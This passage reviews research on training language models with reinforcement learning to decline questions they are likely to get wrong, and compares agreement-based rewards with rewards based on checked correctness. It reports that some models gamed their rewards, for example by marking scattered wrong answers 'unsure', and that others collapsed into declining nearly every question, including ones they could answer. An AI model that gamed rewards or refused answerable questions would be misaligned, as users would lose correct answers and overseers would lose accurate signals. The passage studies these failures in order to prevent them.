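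In the last column, no response is right, so only the confidence reward distinguishes the responses. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small here, so "42, sure" gets an advantage of +1 even though it is wrong. The accuracy reward can correct a wrong majority only if at least one of the ten responses is right.

A single entropy label would treat every answer in this group alike. The group's entropy is 0.90 nats, so a threshold of 1 would class the question as one to answer and make "sure" the desired response even for 36 and 40. A threshold of 0.75 would class it as one to decline and make "unsure" the desired response even for 42. An and Xu illustrate the difference with a hand-picked trivia question about the name of Coca-Cola's juice business, Minute Maid. A model trained by GRPO on entropy labels answered correctly in six of ten responses but marked five of those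 six "unsure". The FiSCoRe model marked all its correct answers "sure" and all its wrong ones "unsure", which is what the finer reward is meant to achieve.

Before training, An and Xu removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1, because too many easy agreements would teach the model to say "sure" too often. If they computed that entropy from ten samples with natural logarithms, the filter would have removed every question on which seven or more answers agreed. It would have removed even the group in the example. The filter therefore also removes questions on which the model is confidently wrong before training, the ones users would most want it to learn to decline.

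### Results on short factual questions

An and Xu trained two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 questions about simple factual relations from the Pararel dataset. They tested the models on Pararel and on three datasets not used in this training: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (queries to Google's search engine) and SciQ (science exam questions).

Their reliability score classes a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training, and unknown otherwise. Reliability is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for how well the trained model still answers known questions and one for how well it declines unknown ones. Suppose a trained model is given 50 known and 50 unknown questions. It answers 40 of the known questions correctly and declines the other 10, and it declines 30 of the unknown questions and gets the other 20 wrong. The two F1 scores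 are 72.7 and 66.7, so reliability is 69.6.

| Model | Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Fine-tuning on entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama3-8B | GRPO on entropy labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama3-8B | FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
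| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on entropy labels | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO on entropy labels | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiSCoRe | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

FiSCoRe did best on all three unfamiliar sets with both models. On Pararel, it scored about five points below R-Tuning with Llama and about six below with Qwen. Qwen without any training, prompted to say whether it was sure, also did better than FiSCoRe there (80.2). FiSCoRe declined too few questions on Pararel. With Llama, it scored 67.1 for declining unknown questions, against 79.6 for R-Tuning.

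Most of the improvement on TriviaQA seems to come from reinforcement learning itself. With Llama, moving from fine-tuning to GRPO on the same entropy labels raised reliability by 17 points, and FiSCoRe added six more. Some of those six may come from the accuracy reward rather than the finer confidence reward. The reliability score also has no category for questions the model learned to answer during training. Llama's accuracy on Pararel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so FiSCoRe taught it to answer questions it had previously got wrong.

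Llama's accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 68.4% to 61.7% on TriviaQA and from 37.1% to 21.7% on Natural Questions. Whether losing those correct answers is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as with any system that can decline to answer.

FiSCoRe saves time at deployment, but less than the switch from ten responses to one suggests. It writes an answer, a confidence word and formatting marks even when it declines, so it took three to four times as long per question as giving a plain short answer.

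### Would it work on long reasoning chains?

Neither model was a reasoning model, and An and Xu capped each training response at 64 tokens. No published study appears to have tested FiSCoRe's reward on long chains, though two papers from 2026 come close.

*REIN* (2026) applies GRPO to mathematical and commonsense reasoning. The model reasons to a draft conclusion, judges whether that conclusion is reliable, and then answers or declines. One reward compares the final decision with an estimate of the model's knowledge based on the whole group of sampled responses. Other rewards check whether the model judged its draft correctly and whether its final answer is correct. The trained model needs only one response per question, as FiSCoRe's does, but the mixture of rewards makes it hard to isolate what the group estimate contributes.

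*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and needs no reference answers. Ten training updates on a single problem with a missing premise raised test accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points across seven benchmarks and roughly halved the length of the models' reasoning on unanswerable questions. However, the training signal is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, rather than agreement. Missing premises also pose a different problem, because chains can agree even when a premise is missing. Rewarding agreement could then train a model to answer questions it should decline.

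FiSCoRe's reward might transfer to long chains, because GRPO already samples a group of chains, so counting their answers takes little extra compute, and a program can compare numbers more easily than sentences. But the model would have to judge, at the end of one chain, how many other chains would have reached the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute poor calibration in reasoning to the difficulty of foreseeing where a long chain will lead. If they are right, this judgment may be much harder for an olympiad problem than for a question about the name of a juice company.

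### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

The main objection to rewarding agreement is that a model can earn the reward by repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. An and Xu added the accuracy reward to prevent this. When they removed it, Qwen2.5-7B instead came to decline almost every question on TriviaQA, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

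FiSCoRe therefore needs a reference answer for every training question. Because it keeps a separate correctness signal, it is not a stand-alone certainty reward under the classification in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Having reference answers also raises the question of why training should not use correctness directly to reward declining, as ternary rewards do.

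Researchers have also used agreement as a reward without any reference answers, though to train models to answer questions rather than decline them. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model trains on the test questions themselves. It samples many responses to each question, often 64, treats the majority answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it. TTRL therefore shows what rewarding agreement does to a model when nothing checks whether its answers are correct.

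Training with agreement as the reward often raises accuracy a great deal. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 19.3% to 57.6%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains such gains as sharpening, which means that training makes the model's initially preferred answers more common. For example, if each stage of training tripled the odds of the majority answer, a share of 40% would become 67%, then 86%, then 95%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

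Sharpening helps when the model's initial confidence matches its correctness and hurts otherwise. He et al. tested rewards based on agreement and on the model's own token probabilities, and performance rose and then fell under all of them. How soon it fell depended mainly on the model, not on the details of the method. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong, so they still recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of test questions. Zuo is a coauthor, which gives the paper's criticism of TTRL some extra weight.

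Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin and colleagues tracked each problem in AIME 2025 and MATH-500 while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Of the problems, 44.5% were solvable before training and stayed solvable, 21.6% lost accuracy during training, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

Accuracy fell on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems with the Llama model, 13.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% with Qwen3-4B, which already had most of the answers right. The Llama model's average accuracy on the same set still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on problems it could already solve outweighed the losses.

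Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period before a correct answer disappears from a model's samples. Early in training, the majority answer to a hard problem often changes from one step to the next. On MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of the Llama model's samples while the majority answer was still changing, but in only 3.3% after the majority had settled. Once the correct answer to a problem had disappeared, it rarely came back.

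This seriously weakens agreement as a signal for when to decline. Before such training, disagreement among the chains could have led the system to decline many of these problems. Afterwards, the chains agree on the wrong answer, so the system would give that answer at the same threshold.

### Withholding the reward when votes are weak

One response is to apply the logic of declining to the training itself. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO gives weak majorities the strongest push. If a share f of the responses matches the majority answer and earns a reward of 1, each of them gets an advantage of

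√((1 − f)/f)

The normalized advantage of each response that gives the majority answer is 0.33 when 90% of responses agree, 0.82 when 60% agree and 2 when only 20% agree. Training therefore reinforces each of these responses most strongly when the majority is only 20%, which is when the majority answer is least likely to be right.

Their method, SCRL, treats the majority answer as correct only if its share is at least 0.375 and it leads the runner-up by more than 0.125. The group that answered 42 six times and 36 three times passes both tests. A group split four, three, two and one fails the second, so no answer earns a positive reward. SCRL can still penalize an answer with a share below 0.125 if the model's token probabilities also show unusually high uncertainty in the responses that gave that answer.

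With 64 responses per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks to 49.3%, against 41.4% for TTRL. Most of that gap comes from Minerva, where TTRL collapsed and peaked at 10.8% while SCRL reached 43.1%. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL averaged 50.9% and TTRL 49.0%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL gained less than a point overall and did worse than TTRL on Minerva. SCRL seems to help mainly by preventing collapse rather than by consistently improving accuracy.

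*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats every sampled answer as possibly correct instead of choosing a single winner, and weights each answer according to its share of the votes. If even the most common answer has a very small share, it penalizes all the responses. It also gives less weight in training to questions on which the original model's answers disagreed. It computes these question weights once, from a frozen copy of the model, so that growing confidence during training cannot change them.

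Trained on 14,000 mathematics problems without reference answers, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% over six benchmarks with RESTRAIN and 42.2% with TTRL. Training with GRPO on reference answers gave 51.4%. RESTRAIN came this close to GRPO because it led by seven points on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged two points below GRPO but was still well ahead of TTRL. With a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, RESTRAIN trailed GRPO by almost four points over all six benchmarks.

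A graded reward can also reinforce a correct answer that only a minority of responses give. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the plain count with a measure of consensus across the whole group of responses. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, it improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting.

These methods all rely on disagreement to detect doubtful votes, so they miss errors on which the samples firmly agree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that such errors generally can't be identified from the model's own samples and require an outside check.

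### Checking the majority answer

Answers from other models can serve as a check on a model's own majority answer. *LLMs as a Jury* compares two criteria for choosing solutions to train on, the model's own majority and the consensus of several different models.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the outside consensus raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on a mathematics benchmark by 4.5 points, while the model's own majority raised it by 1.5. The outside consensus had no such advantage with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, where it added 8.5 points and the model's own majority added 9.0.

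*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. The model samples eight responses, and the majority answer becomes a candidate. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tries to prove that the candidate is correct. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

A correct answer can go unproved if the translation or the proof search fails. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every response zero would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues instead give the majority a very small penalty and divide rewards among the other answers according to their support. For the group with six 42s, three 36s and one 40, the rewards are about −0.002 for each 42, +0.10 for each 36 and −0.30 for the 40. Training then barely changes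 the likelihood of 42 and makes 36 more likely. If all the responses give the same unproved answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Averaged over nine benchmarks, JURY-RL beat majority voting on all three models tested and roughly matched training on reference answers:

| Model | Majority voting | JURY-RL | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
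| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Another comparison by Chen and colleagues makes these gains harder to interpret. In one version they rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed, which by their own formulas is the same as plain majority voting. Yet Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 28.3 with this version and 32.6 with majority voting. Chen and colleagues take the lower score as evidence of how harmful unproved majorities are, but since the rewards are the same, something else must account for the four-point difference, which is larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting.

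The check is imperfect too. Of the answers it accepted in training, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to steps such as the translation into Lean, not to the proof checker. The method also works only on questions that can be stated formally, which excludes the trivia used to test FiSCoRe.

### Why wrong votes can still help

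*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) defends majority-vote rewards against the usual criticism that training makes a wrong majority answer more common. That criticism considers one question at a time, but GRPO adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to parameters they all share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

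The outcome, then, depends on whether errors from different questions push the model in the same direction. Correct labels push it in partly the same direction, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. Errors in unrelated directions largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the batch roughly quadruples the useful part but only doubles the error. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, so a larger batch can't remove them.

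Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from reference answers on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the cosine of the angle between the two updates, where 1 means the same direction. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

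They also corrupted reference labels. Flipping 20% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping about the same number by a rule based on response length cut the cosine to 0.29, and flipping 31% that way made it negative. Widespread misconceptions could act like the length rule, because they produce related errors on many questions. A majority-vote reward would then reinforce them.

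The defense can be reconciled with Lin and colleagues' losses. Wilson and colleagues drew varied questions from a large training set, while TTRL trains on the same test questions many times, so errors on each one can accumulate. Wilson and colleagues say their argument may fail when questions are repeated. Even over nine steps of their own training, errors accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict.

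The full training runs used only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and lasted about 20 steps. Of the difficult MATH-500 problems outside the training set, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of those had a correct one by the end of majority-vote training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on reference answers did better. Over all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training reached 77.2%.

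During majority-vote training, the average share of responses matching the majority answer went from 9 percentage points above average accuracy to 15 points above it. With reference answers, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. So even where wrong votes helped the model answer better, they made its agreement a less reliable sign that it was right. This is the paper's most relevant result for deciding when a model should decline, though it receives little attention there.

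### Rewarding wrong answers for disagreeing

When reference answers are available, a reward can directly discourage shared errors. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, note that an ordinary correctness reward gives every wrong response zero, whether or not they agree, so a model can learn to repeat one error. Their method, CSR, adds a second reward. For a correct response, it is the share of the other responses that agree with it, and for a wrong response, it is the share that disagree.

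If the correct answer for the same ten-response group is 41, each 42 earns 0.44 because it agrees with five of the nine other responses. Each 36 earns 0.78, and the single 40 earns 1. Since 0.44 is below the average of 0.6, training makes 42 less likely, whereas "42, sure" gained under FiSCoRe in the same situation. The second reward is not enough on its own, because if 36 were correct, each 36 would earn only 0.22, less than each wrong 42. The correctness reward has to make up the difference.

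The team trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on that set and three other sets of factual questions. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for Llama, from 0.79 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.74 to 0.80 for Mistral. Training on correctness alone left the averages between 0.75 and 0.78. CSR led to somewhat lower accuracy than correctness alone, with Llama reaching 27.0% on HotpotQA instead of 30.8%.

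CSR makes agreement a better signal, but the deployed model still has to answer each question several times to measure it. CSR also can't correct a wrong answer that every response in a group gives, because all the responses then earn the same reward.

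## The case for rewarding abstention by checked correctness instead

CSR and FiSCoRe both need a reference answer for every training question. A program can score the sampled responses directly against those answers and leave agreement out of the reward, so the model is never rewarded for an error its samples share.

### A reward with three values

Later work on this approach usually starts from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains with GRPO using rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a penalty L of 1, so declining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below one half.

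A binary reward gives +1 to a right answer and −1 to everything else, while a three-valued reward gives 0 for declining. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". The binary reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, the wrong answer gets −1 and declining gets 0, so their advantages are −1 and +1. If the group also contains a right answer, the binary reward discourages declining and the wrong answer equally. When the two rewards were compared, the model trained with the binary reward soon stopped declining almost entirely.

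For their main tests, Wei and colleagues trained ordinary chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The table gives the CRAG results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct when it could read those documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
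| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and raised the share of right ones. The binary reward raised that share further, so the extra right answers probably come from reinforcement learning in general. Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL produces 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2.

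Right answers did not increase in every test. Without retrieved documents, the same model's right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% on average over four question sets, while its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. Llama3.3-70B, a much larger chat model, started with fewer errors on CRAG and had less room to improve. Its wrong answers fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, and its right answers stayed at about 58%.

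Wei and colleagues also sampled several responses per question and took the most common one, counting "I don't know" as a possible answer. As the number of responses grew, the untrained Llama model declined more often, gave fewer wrong answers and gave more right ones. One would expect this if its wrong answers varied while its refusals all counted as the same answer. After fine-tuning on reference answers, or reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, the model almost never declined, however many responses were sampled. With many responses, it could even give more wrong answers than before training. A system could still impose an agreement threshold on such a model, but the model's own refusals would no longer help.

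### One group scored both ways

To see how the two kinds of reward differ, suppose that six of eight responses give the same wrong answer, 36, one gives the right answer, 42, and one says "I don't know". Among the seven responses that give an answer, agreement is 6/7, or 0.86, while the checked correctness rate, p, is 1/7, or 0.14.

The table shows each response's advantage under a reward for matching the majority, under TruthRL, and under a variant called TIAR.

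| Response | Number | Majority reward | TruthRL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (wrong) | 6 | +0.58 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 42 (right) | 1 | −1.73 | +2.33 | +2.33 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | −1.73 | +0.90 | +1.61 |

The majority reward makes the wrong answer more likely and discourages both the right answer and declining. FiSCoRe's confidence reward would also favour answering 36 and adding "sure", though its accuracy reward would work against that. TruthRL rewards the right answer most and declining next. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a right answer discourages declining, but this group contains one and still encourages it.

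If the six matching answers had been right and the seventh wrong, agreement would still be 0.86, but p would also be 0.86 and the advantage of declining under TruthRL would be −0.90. If the six wrong answers had all been different, agreement would drop to 0.14, but p and the TruthRL advantages would not change. Checked correctness does not depend on whether errors agree, which is its main appeal as a training signal.

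*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes the TruthRL advantages as usual, then uses p again by adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each response that declines. Here that adds 0.71, raising the advantage from 0.90 to 1.61. The adjustment is +1 when every attempt is wrong, zero when half are right, and −1 when all are right.

Pan and colleagues add the credit for declining after normalization because including it in the reward would change the advantages of the other responses. If declining earned a reward of 0.71 in this group, the mean and standard deviation would both rise, and the advantage of the single right answer would fall from 2.33 to 1.90. That weakens the training signal on hard questions, where right answers are rare. When they tried including the credit in the reward, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL's reward.

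They also argue that TruthRL's fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. This overstates the difference, because declining already gets a positive advantage under TruthRL whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, and 1 − 2p is positive in exactly the same cases. TIAR therefore encourages or discourages declining in the same cases as TruthRL, only more strongly.

The results were modest, as one would expect from such a small change. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions from CRAG and tested them on AbstentionBench. Its 31 question sets include questions that are unanswerable, ambiguous, out of date or built on a false premise. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score for declining than TruthRL's reward on 17 of the 31 sets, and higher accuracy on 11 of 24.

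If the two methods were equally good and each set were a coin toss, a method named in advance would win at least 17 sets about 36% of the time. Each method also had only one training run. Adding 0.3 × (1 − 2p) cut accuracy on one set of time-sensitive questions from 54% to 37%, while adding 0.5 × (1 − 2p) raised it to 56%. This looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the setting. The averages do not settle which method is better either, since the paper gives 71.9 for TIAR's F1 in one comparison and 72.45 for the TruthRL reward in another. TIAR may help, but this experiment is far too small to tell.

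### Does the model learn to judge each question?

A reward based on checked correctness is meant to teach a model which questions it is likely to get wrong. But it could lower the error rate without teaching this, for instance by making the model decline more often in general.

In a worrying example, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026, *Honesty Is a Race*) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong one. Before training, the model declined 2% of problems and was right on 70% of those it answered. At that accuracy, answering and declining have the same expected reward when L is 2.34. They trained the model at four penalties on either side of that value, for 100 steps each.

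| Penalty L | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the lower penalties, the model kept answering most of the problems it usually failed. At the highest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training, although answering them would have earned more reward than declining. It behaved almost as if it were making one decision for the whole set, based on its average accuracy. If it had treated each problem separately, it would have declined gradually more problems as the penalty rose, starting with those it usually failed.

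This is probably because training on one problem changes the model's tendency to decline on all of them. When the model solves a problem in every sample, the rewards are all equal, so that problem has no effect on training and can't counter the push towards declining from harder ones.

At a penalty of 2.9 the model kept answering because its accuracy passed 0.75 within 40 steps of training. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between getting better at answering and giving up on it. At 9.4, accuracy reached 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, well short of 0.90, before the model stopped answering. The model showed some sign of judgement at 2.9, where it declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and 1% of the rest. These are only six runs of one small model, so the switch may be less sudden in larger ones.

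Tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models suggest that training teaches some judgement about when to decline, but little that sampling could not already provide. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare TruthRL with the untrained model at the same coverage. They separate two ways of lowering selective risk, giving better answers and declining the right questions. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 25 questions, including 20 of those 40, and corrects a net three of the others. That leaves 17 errors among 75 answers, a selective risk of 23%. Declining accounts for 20 of the 23 errors removed, and better answering for three.

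Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the untrained model had got wrong. When the untrained model used semantic entropy to decline the same number of questions, the figure was 84.6%. Using the probability the model assigned to its answer gave only 59.5%. TruthRL still had the lower selective risk, but its average advantage over semantic entropy came entirely from better answers.

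This led the team to train for accuracy alone and use a separate confidence estimator, with an adjustable threshold, to decide when the model should decline. Their best version used a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Its selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The classifier needs labelled answers for training. Accuracy training also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, which makes the approach less favourable to agreement than it may seem.

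Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, reached a similar conclusion using plain agreement. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or decline, rewarding a right answer with 1, declining with 0.5 and a wrong answer with 0. For comparison, they sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and declined the same number of questions as the trained model had, choosing those with the least agreement.

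Models trained with reference answers scored on average 0.8 points below this simple rule on new questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Using the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader raised the score to 0.3 points above the rule, which is within the margin of error. The main benefit of training was speed, since the trained model needs one response where the rule needs 32.

Their data also include errors like the one in the group of eight, with at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 answers agreeing on a wrong answer. The trained models declined 24% to 45% of these questions, while the agreement rule declined at most 26%. So rewarding abstention by checked correctness does seem to help somewhat with shared errors on new questions. But the trained models also declined more questions on which the untrained model was confident and right. These were six times as common as the shared errors,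 and the losses on them cancelled the gain.

### When the size of the penalty stops mattering

Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO includes this division, which can remove the control that the penalty is supposed to give.

Take a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal. With a penalty of 0.1, the mean reward is −0.0875, so declining is 0.0875 above the mean. With a penalty of 10, it is 8.75 above. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into +2.65. *EchoSpec* (2026), which trains search agents to decline when the evidence is poor, gives the general formula. If k of G responses decline and the rest are wrong, each refusal gets an advantage of

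√((G − k)/k)

whatever the penalty. In its experiments, a penalty of only 0.1 drove declining on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. At that penalty, answering should pay whenever the chance of being right exceeds about 9%. Subtracting the mean without dividing kept the rate of declining under control.

The same cancellation occurs in any group with only two different rewards, so the penalty's size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals. That may be why the evidence on TruthRL is mixed. When Wei and colleagues set the reward for declining to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions, respectively. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for declining, coverage barely changed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* notes that another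 method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. Offering users a choice this way takes a lot of compute, and it works only if the penalty has the intended effect.

A collapse into declining is also hard to undo. If every response in a group declines, the model learns nothing from that question. Training usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original version, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues mathematically that the penalty's pull back toward that version can vanish too.

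Search agents are especially prone to the problem, because declining at once is much easier than searching several times. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia for questions that require combining several facts. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. When they started from the ordinary chat model, a reward of 0.05 for declining made it decline 99.9% of questions. Early in training many groups probably contain no right answer, and in those groups normalization gives a reward of 0.05 the same effect as a reward of 0.5.

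Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. Before this training, they run a version of the model that never declines and measure its checked correctness rate p on every training question. The reward for declining starts at

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3 and γ is 1, declining earns 0.70, far more than the 0.30 that an attempt earns on average. If γ is 0.2, declining earns only 0.21 and answering is better. With that setting, an attempt is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.25. During training, the reward falls if a batch contains more refusals than the values of p predict and rises if it contains fewer.

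AWA-RL worked best with a model that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples by a stronger model. Averaged over three question sets, with γ at 0.2:

| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 44% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 35% |
| AWA-RL | 52.9% | 19.2% | 34% |

AWA-RL gave about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2 and four percentage points more right ones. It also avoided the collapse when training started from the ordinary chat model. The evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the value of p can go out of date as the model improves. Wei and colleagues found that fixed labels of this sort did not help TruthRL. When they gave a reward of +1 for declining questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 samples, the gap between right and wrong answers on CRAG shrank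 from 37.2 to 32.7 points. AWA-RL's adjustment during training may explain the difference.

### When the reference answers are wrong or missing

All these methods rely on a program that accurately checks whether a response is right. If the program marks right answers as wrong, p comes out too low and training rewards declining too much. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to compare each response with the reference. When they switched to a simple rule-based check, TruthRL's model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and almost none right, and declined the rest.

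Yue and Vance found the same thing on NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions. Their text-matching check rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. Four of six Qwen runs ended up declining every question. The Llama models declined 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model.

When there are no reference answers, a second language model often judges whether an answer is correct. Yue and Vance tested judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. At an ordinary threshold, the main judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and models trained on its judgments learned to answer every question. The threshold therefore had to be stricter, which caused a less obvious problem.

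Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states on a test list, including Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with a strict judge, which accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, it declined to answer for 98% of those 187, though none of the test questions had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had declined, so it had not forgotten them.

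A few training examples caused the problem. The 750 training questions included 12 about former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the reference check did, and changed only those 12 by hand. Llama declined to give 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted in training, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall rate of declining stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the change. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem either, because the judges rejected the same correct answers.

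This strengthens the case for reference answers over a judge of about the model's own size. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, avoided the problem without seeing the reference answers, and models trained with it as the judge kept answering almost all the former-state capitals they knew. Agreement among sampled answers worked nearly as well without a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct; otherwise, they rewarded only declining. Unlike TTRL, this method fixes the votes before training starts, so the model cannot increase its reward by making its answers agree.

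Over six combinations of model and question set, models trained with this reward scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with reference answers and 2.0 points below those trained with Sonnet as the judge. None of the 18 runs with this reward collapsed. The models declined to answer about one in ten questions on capitals of former states that they had known, compared with at most 2% for models trained with reference answers.

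Qwen on TriviaQA was the exception, with the agreement reward scoring 3.4 points lower. In most combinations, answers were right half the time when 8 to 23 of the 32 samples agreed, but this one needed 29. With the threshold at 20, training rewarded many wrong answers that the samples shared, and the model learned to answer almost everything. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the gap. The six matching wrong answers in the group of eight, a share of 0.75, would pass a threshold of 20 out of 32 but fail one of 27. Finding the right threshold required some questions with known answers, though far fewer than training on checked correctness does.

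## The case against trusting agreement

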